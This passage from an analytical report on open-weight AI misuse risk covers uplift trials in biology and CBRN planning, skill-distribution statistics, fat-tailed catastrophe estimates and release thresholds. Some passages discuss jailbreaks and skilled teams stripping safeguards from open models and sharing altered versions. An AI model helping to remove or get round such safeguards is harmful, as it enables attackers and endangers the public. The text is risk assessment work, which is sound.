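App stores can remove nudify apps, and payment firms can refuse to serve the subscription sites that the IWF has found selling access to AI models of children. Determined offenders can avoid both measures. One seller, whose advertisement the IWF quotes, accepted only the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and someone who already has the files doesn't need an app store or a payment firm. These measures are likely to work best against casual users, who may give up if the tool is no longer easy to find.

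These harms also force hosts, charities and the police to spend money checking models and images. A developer who publishes a better image model can add to that work without paying for it.

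## Which matters more: help to the average attacker or to the most capable?

Phishing and deepfakes need little skill, so the average user's gain from a model is a fairly good basis for estimating their total harm. Some other attacks are so difficult that almost nobody can carry them out. Their harm depends on the few people who succeed, and the average user's gain can be a poor guide to how many will.

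### A small shift near a high bar

Suppose an attack requires more skill than almost anyone has, and skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Standard deviations measure how far a person is from the average. About 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above average, and about 0.1% are more than three above. The table shows what happens if a model raises everyone's skill by 0.2 standard deviations.

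| Skill needed (standard deviations above average) | Capable people per million, before | Capable people per million, after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 579,000 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 22,800 | 35,900 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 2,555 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 32 | 72 | 2.3 |

The same small shift has a larger relative effect on harder tasks. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect the shift reliably. With 75 in each group, they would miss it about three times in four.

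The number of extra people who clear the bar shrinks as the bar rises, from about 1,200 per million at three standard deviations above the mean to about 40 at four. Doubling the tiny number of people above a high bar matters only if some of them want to attack and each successful attack does great harm.

The people who become capable of an attack with a model's help were already just below the skill it requires. If that threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, they come from the most skilled 0.3% of the population, so a test on beginners may provide little information about them.

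The example also assumes that everyone gains equally. If the average rises by 0.2 but the spread of skill also widens by 10%, because the best users gain most, four times as many people clear the bar at three as before. If the spread narrows by 10% instead, the number falls by about 30%. A real fall is unlikely, because skilled people could stop using a model that hindered them, but the number of capable attackers might barely change. The average gain therefore isn't enough to predict how many people will succeed.

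### Large gains for a few people

A model might instead help a few people a great deal and most people not at all. If 10 people in 1,000 each gain 50 points on a 100-point test, the average gain is half a point.

A trial of 150 people would include one or two of these 10 in 1,000 on average, but only half the participants would get the model, so there is a 47% chance that the group with the model would include none of them. Researchers would need about 300 people in that group for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, they might dismiss a single high score as a fluke, and the group's median (the middle score) would not reflect it.

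### What novices achieved in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe what was then the largest public trial of language models in practical laboratory work. In summer 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

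Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group also reached the step.

These results are compatible with a wide range of effects. The 95% confidence interval for the core tasks runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed, which would have made an effect easier to find.

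With all five tasks pooled, models raised the success rate on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is evidence against a very large average effect in mid-2025, but it does not rule out a larger gain for a rare individual.

Hong and colleagues also looked at whether some kinds of people gained more than others, but only for growing cells, because too few participants completed the other tasks. They found no clear difference by reasoning ability, experience of biology or experience with language models, and people who used the models more were not clearly more successful. This is weak evidence against the idea that persistence alone leads to large gains, because there were only 77 users.

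The participants' situation also differed from a determined attacker's. They could not study the tasks at home or ask other people for help, and they had at most 156 hours in the laboratory. But the researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

The models themselves caused some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' conversations. The models of mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice, and models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore a weak guide to what a novice could do now, though novices might still struggle with the practical work even with better advice.

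### What novices achieved on computers and on paper

On computer-based tasks, the average gain was much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

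On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for novices without them and 31.0% for experts who used the internet but no models. Answering such questions is only part of what an attacker would have to do, and no participant carried out an experiment.

Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. A more skilled user might get much of the help that the average novice missed. But only ten people took the written tests, too few to estimate how common such users are.

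*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which Amazon ran with 527 participants who had limited scientific training. They wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a language model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model, then used it to improve the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

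Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if an average score rose by at least 10% of the scale and the rise was statistically significant. Both conditions had to hold for people writing a new plan and for people improving an old one. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model.

The rule detects widely shared help well, but it can miss large gains for a few people. In the earlier example, 10 people in 1,000 gained 50 points, which raised the average by half a point, a twentieth of the 10-point rise that Amazon's rule would require.

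The same average can also describe very different sets of plans. Technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Every plan might have had about a 7% chance, or seven plans in 100 might have been certain to work while the rest had no chance. Someone looking for the most dangerous users would want to know which case was closer to the truth.

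### One person with most of the points

The spread is easier to see in a small trial by Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 20 people without a scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert scored the plans.

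| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One participant in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Reflection AI noted this outlier and the small sample, and concluded that neither model materially helped novices.

That conclusion is reasonable for the typical participant, but the trial can't establish it for the most successful one. The trial had no internet-only group, so nobody knows whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well without a model. The expert also judged a written plan, which might have failed in a laboratory.

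The trial also provides little evidence that Beam is safer. Suppose one user in ten could reach a high score with either model. A group of ten would include no such user 35% of the time, so the gap between the two averages could easily be due to chance.

### Do experts need AI least?

Gupta and colleagues excluded experts because, they argue, people with advanced training can already plan such attacks, and safety policies focus on people whom a model newly enables. They also excluded people with no scientific training from every area except nuclear smuggling, because such people could not act on the model's instructions.

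On this view, models mainly help novices, who still lack materials and practical skill. The laboratory trial gives this view some support, because most participants failed the core tasks even with a laboratory.

Researchers disagree about how much protection this lack of skill offers. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) respond to the idea that attackers need know-how that people acquire only through practice, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this argument. More than half of the participants with only the internet grew cells, a task that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor, but far fewer completed the other core tasks.

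The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift for novices. If that uplift multiplied the risk from novices by five and left all other risk unchanged, the forecast would imply that novices account for a quarter of the current risk. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for example by expecting most novices to fail for lack of materials.

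The argument that experts need AI least is also incomplete. An expert starts with a much better chance of success, so they can gain less in relative terms and still account for more of the added risk. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a difficult attack.

| Attackers | Attempts per year | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Added successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
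| Novices | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.04 |
| Skilled people | 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.05 |

AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed and skilled people only one and a half times as likely, yet the skilled people account for more of the added successes. But if novices made 10,000 attempts, they would add 0.4 successes a year, eight times as many as the skilled people. Which group matters more therefore depends on how many people in each would try, which trials of volunteers can't measure, and on how much harm each group does when it succeeds.

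Experts may also get more than novices from an unreliable model. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can recognise bad advice and ask precise questions, while a novice may not notice a mistake. A model too unreliable to guide a beginner could still save a competent team time. This is plausible, but the older evidence does not show large gains. A 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, listed by Gupta and colleagues, found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which is now far out of date.

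Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude chatbot for risky biological work. A focus on beginners would therefore miss some users of concern. The five cases can't show how much Claude helped or whether the scientists meant any harm.

Across nine hacking scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that neither low-skill nor high-skill attackers consistently got more help from AI. This finding is tentative because simulated experts made most of the estimates. Low-skill crime can still account for most of the total cost because it is so common, as in the earlier cybercrime estimate.

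### Company thresholds for novices and experts

Companies often set separate biological thresholds for novices and experts. OpenAI's High level, which it applied to gpt-oss, concerns novices and known threats, while its Critical level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one threshold for people with basic technical training and a higher one for state programmes with expert teams.

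Other companies describe the attacker differently. Gupta and colleagues compared company policies and found that Amazon's refers to people who are not subject experts, while Google DeepMind's describes attackers by their resources. A rich group without scientists, or a trained scientist without money, could therefore count under one company's threshold but not the other's.

Most of the hacking thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared do not specify the attacker's skill. OpenAI's High level includes automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its Critical level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help adds expected harm on a severe scale. A company can test a model against a capability threshold without guessing who will use it, but a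 test of the model alone can't show how many more people could carry out an attack.

Putting the novice threshold below the expert one makes sense if the expert threshold is about inventing new threats, because explaining a known method to a beginner should be easier than improving on what specialists can do. But a model might help a trained person carry out a known attack before it can guide a beginner through one. A company that treated a model as safe because novices still failed would miss this risk.

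The trials similarly left out many people with intermediate skill. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods, and Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a completed degree in the relevant science. Graduates and laboratory technicians are often more skilled than these participants but still unable to carry out an attack alone. They may be among the people who would need only a small improvement to do so.

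### How skilled users pass capability to unskilled ones

The most capable users of open-weight models can increase what everyone else can do. Tse and colleagues describe four levels of user. Ordinary users rely on existing software and published tricks for bypassing safeguards. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single computer, and professional teams can retrain all of it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

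A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download, so only one team has to succeed. If 100 teams each had an independent 5% chance of producing a usable version, the chance that at least one did so would be 99.4%. Ordinary users would almost certainly get the model even though the average team would fail.

The participants with Beam may have done worse partly because it refused to help them. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 scored 60%. If refusals do explain part of the difference, a team that removed them from Beam and shared the result could eliminate much of its apparent advantage.

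Someone who downloads a model altered to answer harmful requests can gain its knowledge, but not manual skill or access to materials. Such a model therefore matters most for attacks that people can carry out largely with software, such as hacking or making sexual deepfakes. For a biological weapon, it might improve a novice's plan but leave much of the practical work as difficult as before.

The cost of running large models also limits the spread, and Tse and colleagues think it concentrates misuse of the largest ones among well-resourced actors. A skilled team could run an altered version for other people, but those users would depend on a service that the authorities might be able to shut down.

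Because of this transfer, Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it after fine-tuning. A trial of ordinary users would best fit that recommendation if participants received the most dangerous version a skilled team could make. Hong and colleagues partly did this by using models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, but they warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

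## How should rare catastrophes be weighed?

Skilled attackers matter partly because a few of their attacks could do enormous harm. The expected-harm formula includes such attacks in h, the average harm per successful attack. But when some harms are vastly larger than others, h can depend mostly on events so rare that nobody has seen one.

### How much the largest events contribute

Human height has thin tails. The tallest 1% of adults account for only about 1.1% of everyone's combined height, because nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. In a fat-tailed distribution the largest 1% can account for most of the total. The usual model is a power law:

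P(X > x) = (x/m)^−a, for x above m

X is the size of an event, m is the smallest size to which the law applies, and a is the tail exponent. The smaller a is, the fatter the tail.

If a is 1.4, events at least ten times as large are about 25 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds about 40% as much to the total as the step before. If a is 1, events at least ten times as large are exactly ten times as rare, so every step adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. This is why the distribution has no finite mean when a is 1 or less.

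When a is above 1, the mean is m × a/(a − 1), and the largest events, a fraction p of all events, account for a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the total.

| Tail exponent (a) | Median event | Mean event | Share of the total from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3m | 1.5m | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4m | 2m | 10% |
| 1.4 | 1.6m | 3.5m | 27% |
| 1.1 | 1.9m | 11m | 66% |
| 1 or less | 2m or more | no finite mean | – |

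The median hardly changes down the table, so the size of a typical event is a poor guide to the mean. When a is 1.1, about 93% of events are smaller than the mean. The average of a small sample will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

### Terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical fluke. Their database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 records 2,749 deaths in New York, more than five times the toll of the next largest attack, a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq.

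They removed the New York attack from the data and fitted a power law to the other attacks that killed at least ten people. The fit gave an a of about 1.4. (They report 2.4, because they use a different form of the equation whose exponent is one higher.) On this estimate, a deadly attack had a 2.7 in 100,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. The chance of at least one such attack among 13,274 was:

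1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 = 30%

The estimated probability depended on the choice of curve. With the start of the tail estimated from the data, the power law gave 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of an event's size follows a bell curve, gave 11%, and a third curve gave 19%. The data were not enough to tell which of the three was right, but all of them made an attack of that size too likely to count as a fluke.

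The number of attacks mattered even more. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19–46% chance of another attack that large if the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. The chance was 4–12% with 400 a year and 64–94% with 10,000. Aggregate harm and tail risk are therefore connected, because a model that makes ordinary attacks more common can make a catastrophic one more likely, even if it doesn't help anyone plan a larger attack.

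Other statisticians questioned how precise such estimates are. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. A 90% interval should contain the true probability 90% of the time. In four of their six tests, the intervals contained it about that often or more, but in the other two they did so only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of those two, the method tended to estimate a fatter tail than the data had.

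In their *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended giving the power law some priority because it was the only proposed curve with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. But they acknowledged that statisticians have no clear way to choose between curves that fit the same data but lead to conflicting conclusions about extreme events.

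The method also assumes that attacks are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A new technology could change that distribution, so the historical estimate is better for describing the baseline than for predicting what AI would add.

### Epidemics

Epidemics appear to have an even fatter tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They estimated a at about 0.62, which would make the mean infinite.

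The true mean can't be infinite, because no epidemic can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore capped deaths at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion and calculated a "shadow mean". For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, it was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a historical average of 13.9 million. The shadow mean is higher because it allows for epidemics larger than any on record.

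Their estimate of a is imprecise. The standard error they report implies a 95% range from roughly 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values for which the mean is finite even without the cap.

In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) objected that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits the same data. Corral simulated epidemics from a log-normal and found the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. The estimate of a was also unstable, rising as Corral restricted the data to larger epidemics. A power law fit the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but the log-normal fit significantly better once Corral included smaller ones.

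Rare events dominate the average under either distribution, so the dispute matters less for policy than it might seem. With deaths capped at 7.7 billion, the log-normal that Corral fitted has a mean of about 14 million deaths, nearly three times the historical average. The largest 1% of epidemics account for about four-fifths of the expected deaths. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on extrapolating far beyond the data.

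### Years without a disaster

If an event happens at a steady average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). It falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n a year.

Three years without a catastrophe are compatible with an average rate of one a year, and ten years without one are compatible with an average rate of three a decade. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

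White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, uses the assassinations of US presidents as an example. In 1864 nobody had assassinated a US president, so a forecaster relying on the past would have expected no assassinations over the next 40 years. Assassins killed three presidents between 1865 and 1901. The 3/n rule would have been a better guide. After 75 years without an assassination, it puts the upper limit on the rate at 3/75, or 4% a year, and at that rate there is about a 22% chance of three or more in 40 years.

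Years without a catastrophe also do little to settle disagreements about how likely one is. Suppose someone thinks the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of three years without one is 99.1% if the lower figure is right and 95.6% if the higher one is. After three such years, the person's confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to 51%.

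The relevant period can be very short for AI. If a new model changes the rate of attacks, only the time since its release is evidence of its effect. Six months without a disaster give an upper bound of six events a year.

One catastrophe a year is only an upper bound on the rate, based on three years without one. Other evidence makes a rate that high implausible, including the long period before modern AI without comparable attacks.

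### The demand for observed harm

People who favour open release sometimes ask for evidence that open models have already caused serious harm. This is reasonable for common harms such as fraud or deepfakes, but for rare catastrophes it means giving the risk no weight until the first one happens.

In the earlier sabotage example, the model added $10 million a year in expected harm. An assessor who waited for a successful attack would wait 500 years on average. By then the model would have added $5 billion in expected harm, and the assessor would have recorded none of it.

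The demand has a sensible motive, since people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, and the lack of one so far will never prove them wrong. But assessors can collect evidence on the separate terms of the formula instead of waiting for deaths or relying on imagination. For example, they can test what a model can do, run trials with volunteers and study past attempts.

Smaller events can also help in estimating the risk of large ones, if the same process produces both. Clauset and Woodard think this may be true of terrorism in general. It is much less plausible for biological attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Many of the attacks used agents such as anthrax and ricin, which do not spread from person to person, so their death tolls are weak evidence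 about a deliberate epidemic.

### From capability tests to expected deaths

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, tried to estimate that risk by combining evidence about each step. The estimate covers only individuals or very small groups who release a virus and cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. Righetti multiplied the number of people with enough training and money, the share who could make a virus without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an epidemic follows, and the average number of deaths.

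Righetti then imagined an AI system that raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11% and helps them write attack plans that specialists judge satisfactory. The table gives central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Without such AI | With such AI, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People with the ability | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
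| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is because the calculation assumes that AI only doubles the share of biologists with doctorates who could succeed, and Righetti thinks they are the most likely to try.

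The central figures for deaths are medians of many simulated estimates. A decision based on expected harm needs the average, which is higher because the range extends much further above the median than below it. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, the range in the last column implies an average of nearly 60,000 deaths a year, about four times the median. An assessor who uses the median as the expected value leaves out most of what the tail adds to expected harm.

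The assumed average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic also depends on the tail. Righetti compared several distributions based on natural epidemics and expert forecasts. Most gave averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

The least certain input is how many people would try, and its effect depends on their ability. In the model, raising science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, with nothing else changed, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If one in a million of those graduates also tried each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. AI could affect both the success rate and the number of attempts, since people may be more willing to attempt something that looks achievable.

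Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the estimates. Their median estimate of expected deaths with AI was 8,000 a year, with individual estimates ranging from 550 to 250,000. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers, so their agreement is weaker support than independent agreement would be. Some of them also disagreed so strongly about particular inputs that their ranges did not overlap.

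The figures assume no safeguards, so they apply better to an open-weight model than to a well-protected closed one. They still don't measure the marginal risk of releasing a particular model, because attackers might already have similar help from another model.

### What experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI.

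| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with two sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The first set of safeguards requires developers to keep the weights of leading models closed and to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing refusals. The second requires companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove almost all the added risk.

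Publishing the weights of such a model would violate the first requirement. But the survey combined closed weights with jailbreak protection, so the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from keeping weights closed. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% isn't necessarily caused by AI's ability on the test either, because a world in which AI reaches that level may differ in other ways that affect the forecast.

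Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Forecasters in a later survey overestimated how much AI would help beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 27% of beginners with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Experts can therefore underestimate progress on tests and overestimate its practical effect.

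Opinions also varied widely in that later survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 77 forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidental releases, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. For an outbreak with exactly 100,000 deaths, those probabilities correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

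After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of forecasts narrowed. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, so part of the convergence may reflect conformity rather than better information.

### Why there is still no numerical threshold

Anterola and colleagues could not set a numerical threshold for biological risk in July 2026, partly because they lacked data on real attacks. Analysts can check each term of the expected-harm formula against such data for cybercrime, but the record of sophisticated biological attacks contains almost no attempts, no measured success rate and no typical death toll. Experts can refine their estimates of biological risk, but they have no outcomes to test them against.

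Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covers the whole process from idea to attack, is hard enough to distinguish the best models, and has the backing of more than one company, but found none. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These differences may be noise, because the trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals.

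Tests that cover only some stages of an attack can mislead, because the attack must succeed at every stage. If an attack has four stages with success rates of 50%, 10%, 10% and 50%, its overall chance of success is 0.25%. Perfect AI help with the first stage would only double that chance, but raising both of the 10% stages to 30% would multiply it by nine. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, where models already do very well, while the physical stages are harder to test. Anterola and colleagues add that attackers may have several routes through some stages and that automation is weakening physical barriers, so the difficult stages may offer less protection than this kind of calculation suggests.

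Righetti's estimated range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year can justify spending money on safeguards, because even the low end is serious. But the range is too wide to serve as a threshold for auditing one model, since two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts from the same test results.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus

Economists had a similar argument about climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails can dominate cost-benefit analysis. Limited data can't rule out extreme values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He showed that this kind of uncertainty can produce a fat-tailed forecast even when the underlying process has thin tails.

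The argument also depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to people when they are poor. Economists often assume that it is worth c^−η times as much as it is today, where c is consumption as a fraction of today's level and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2 and consumption falls by 90%, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as it is today.

A simplified example shows how the tail can dominate the expected value. Suppose the chance that future consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra future dollar, relative to one today, is then k/(k − η) if k is greater than η, and infinite otherwise.

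If η is 2, an extra future dollar is worth three of today's dollars when k is 3, and infinitely many when k is 2. But the chance of losing at least 90% of consumption is only 0.1% in the first case and 1% in the second, and we might never have enough data to tell the two cases apart.

Weitzman called his general result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it implies that society should give up almost everything today for a little more security in the worst futures. He did not read it that way, and accepted that a real calculation needs some limit, such as a finite value for the survival of civilisation. But the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to set.

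The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society should pay any price it can afford to remove even the tiniest chance of total ruin, for instance from an asteroid. Nordhaus thought this did not credibly describe what people want. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would happen only if governments failed to respond as they learned more.

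The first part of Nordhaus's reply also applies to AI. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so expected deaths are finite, and a small enough probability makes them negligible. The second part is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer who learns that a model is dangerous can't recall it. Governments could still respond, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

The practical problem Weitzman identified remains even with a finite limit. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing 8 billion people adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, more than half of Righetti's central estimate for lone attackers with AI. A one-in-a-billion chance adds only eight. No available evidence can distinguish those two probabilities, yet the choice between them could decide a cost-benefit analysis.

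### Maximising expected value or capping the chance of disaster

One rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, meaning expected benefit minus expected harm. Another is to set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster and compare benefits only among the options that stay below it. The table applies both rules to two imaginary releases, assuming that a disaster would cost $10 trillion and that a release may add at most 0.005 percentage points to the annual probability of one.

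| Release | Annual benefit | Added annual chance of disaster | Added expected harm per year | Expected-value rule | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion | Allow | Refuse |
| B | $0.2 billion | 0.004% | $0.4 billion | Refuse | Allow |

Neither rule is always stricter. The cap rules out A despite its large benefits but allows B, which does more harm than good on average.

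The best argument for a cap is that some losses are final. An insurer can accept a small chance of a large payout because premiums from thousands of other policies cover the loss. Nothing could make up for human extinction in this way, so a good average across many possible futures is little help if the one that happens is a catastrophe.

A cap is also easier to calculate when the average is unstable. A power law with a = 0.62 and no upper limit has an infinite mean, but the chance that an event exceeds 1,000 times the minimum size is about 1.4%. Cirillo and Taleb similarly note that Dutch engineers designed their dykes to withstand extreme sea levels, not average ones.

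The main weakness of a cap is that it ignores how far a disaster exceeds the threshold. If a disaster is defined as at least 100,000 deaths, a simple cap treats an epidemic that kills 100,000 people and one that kills a billion as equally bad. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting lower caps for larger disasters. They would also need to consider disasters that a release might prevent, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. A cap close to zero that ignored such benefits could forbid almost any powerful technology.

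The cap in the table, like any limit on single releases, also doesn't control the total risk. To do that, a government would have to cap the combined risk of all releases and decide how much of that cap each release may use.

Both rules depend on a probability that nobody knows well. Suppose a government capped the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic at 1%. Righetti's central estimate with AI is 1.05%, just over the limit, with a range of 0.15% to 12.75%. The reviewers' median is 0.6%, which is under it. Developers could not show that the risk was almost certainly below 1%, and critics could not show that it was almost certainly above 1%, so the government's decision would depend on which side had to prove its case.

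## Do the same objections count against closed models?

None of the three objections depends on a model's weights being public. Closed models also improve in small steps, a harm that affects one user in a million adds up on a service with hundreds of millions of users, and a closed model might help someone cause a catastrophe. People who favour open release can therefore reply that if these objections are good reasons to withhold a model's weights, they are also good reasons to withhold closed models.

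Some evidence supports the reply. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, calls ChatGPT, a closed service, the world's most popular chatbot. Closed models are also more capable on average, and people who try to bypass AI safeguards still often succeed. Their capability advantage can be small, though. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge in August 2025.

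Even if the parity reply succeeded, it would not show that open release is safe, because a government could respond by restricting both open and closed models. The reply succeeds completely only if a model does as much harm when offered through a company's service as when anyone can download it.

### How much harm each form of access allows

Anterola and colleagues estimate this difference with exposure factors, which compare the harm from each form of access with the harm from ordinary public access to the same model. The table combines the factors with their cybercrime calculation for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

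| Form of access | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.0 | $135.8 billion |
| Ordinary public service | 1.0 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's own staff only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

All the factors are the team's own assumptions, with no cited source. Each one combines five quantities:

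exposure = access × usable capability × speed × share undetected + leakage

Access is the share of attackers who can get hold of the model, and leakage covers other routes such as theft. For the service limited to vetted customers, access is 0.01 for the least skilled criminals, who rarely pass identity checks, and almost 1 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

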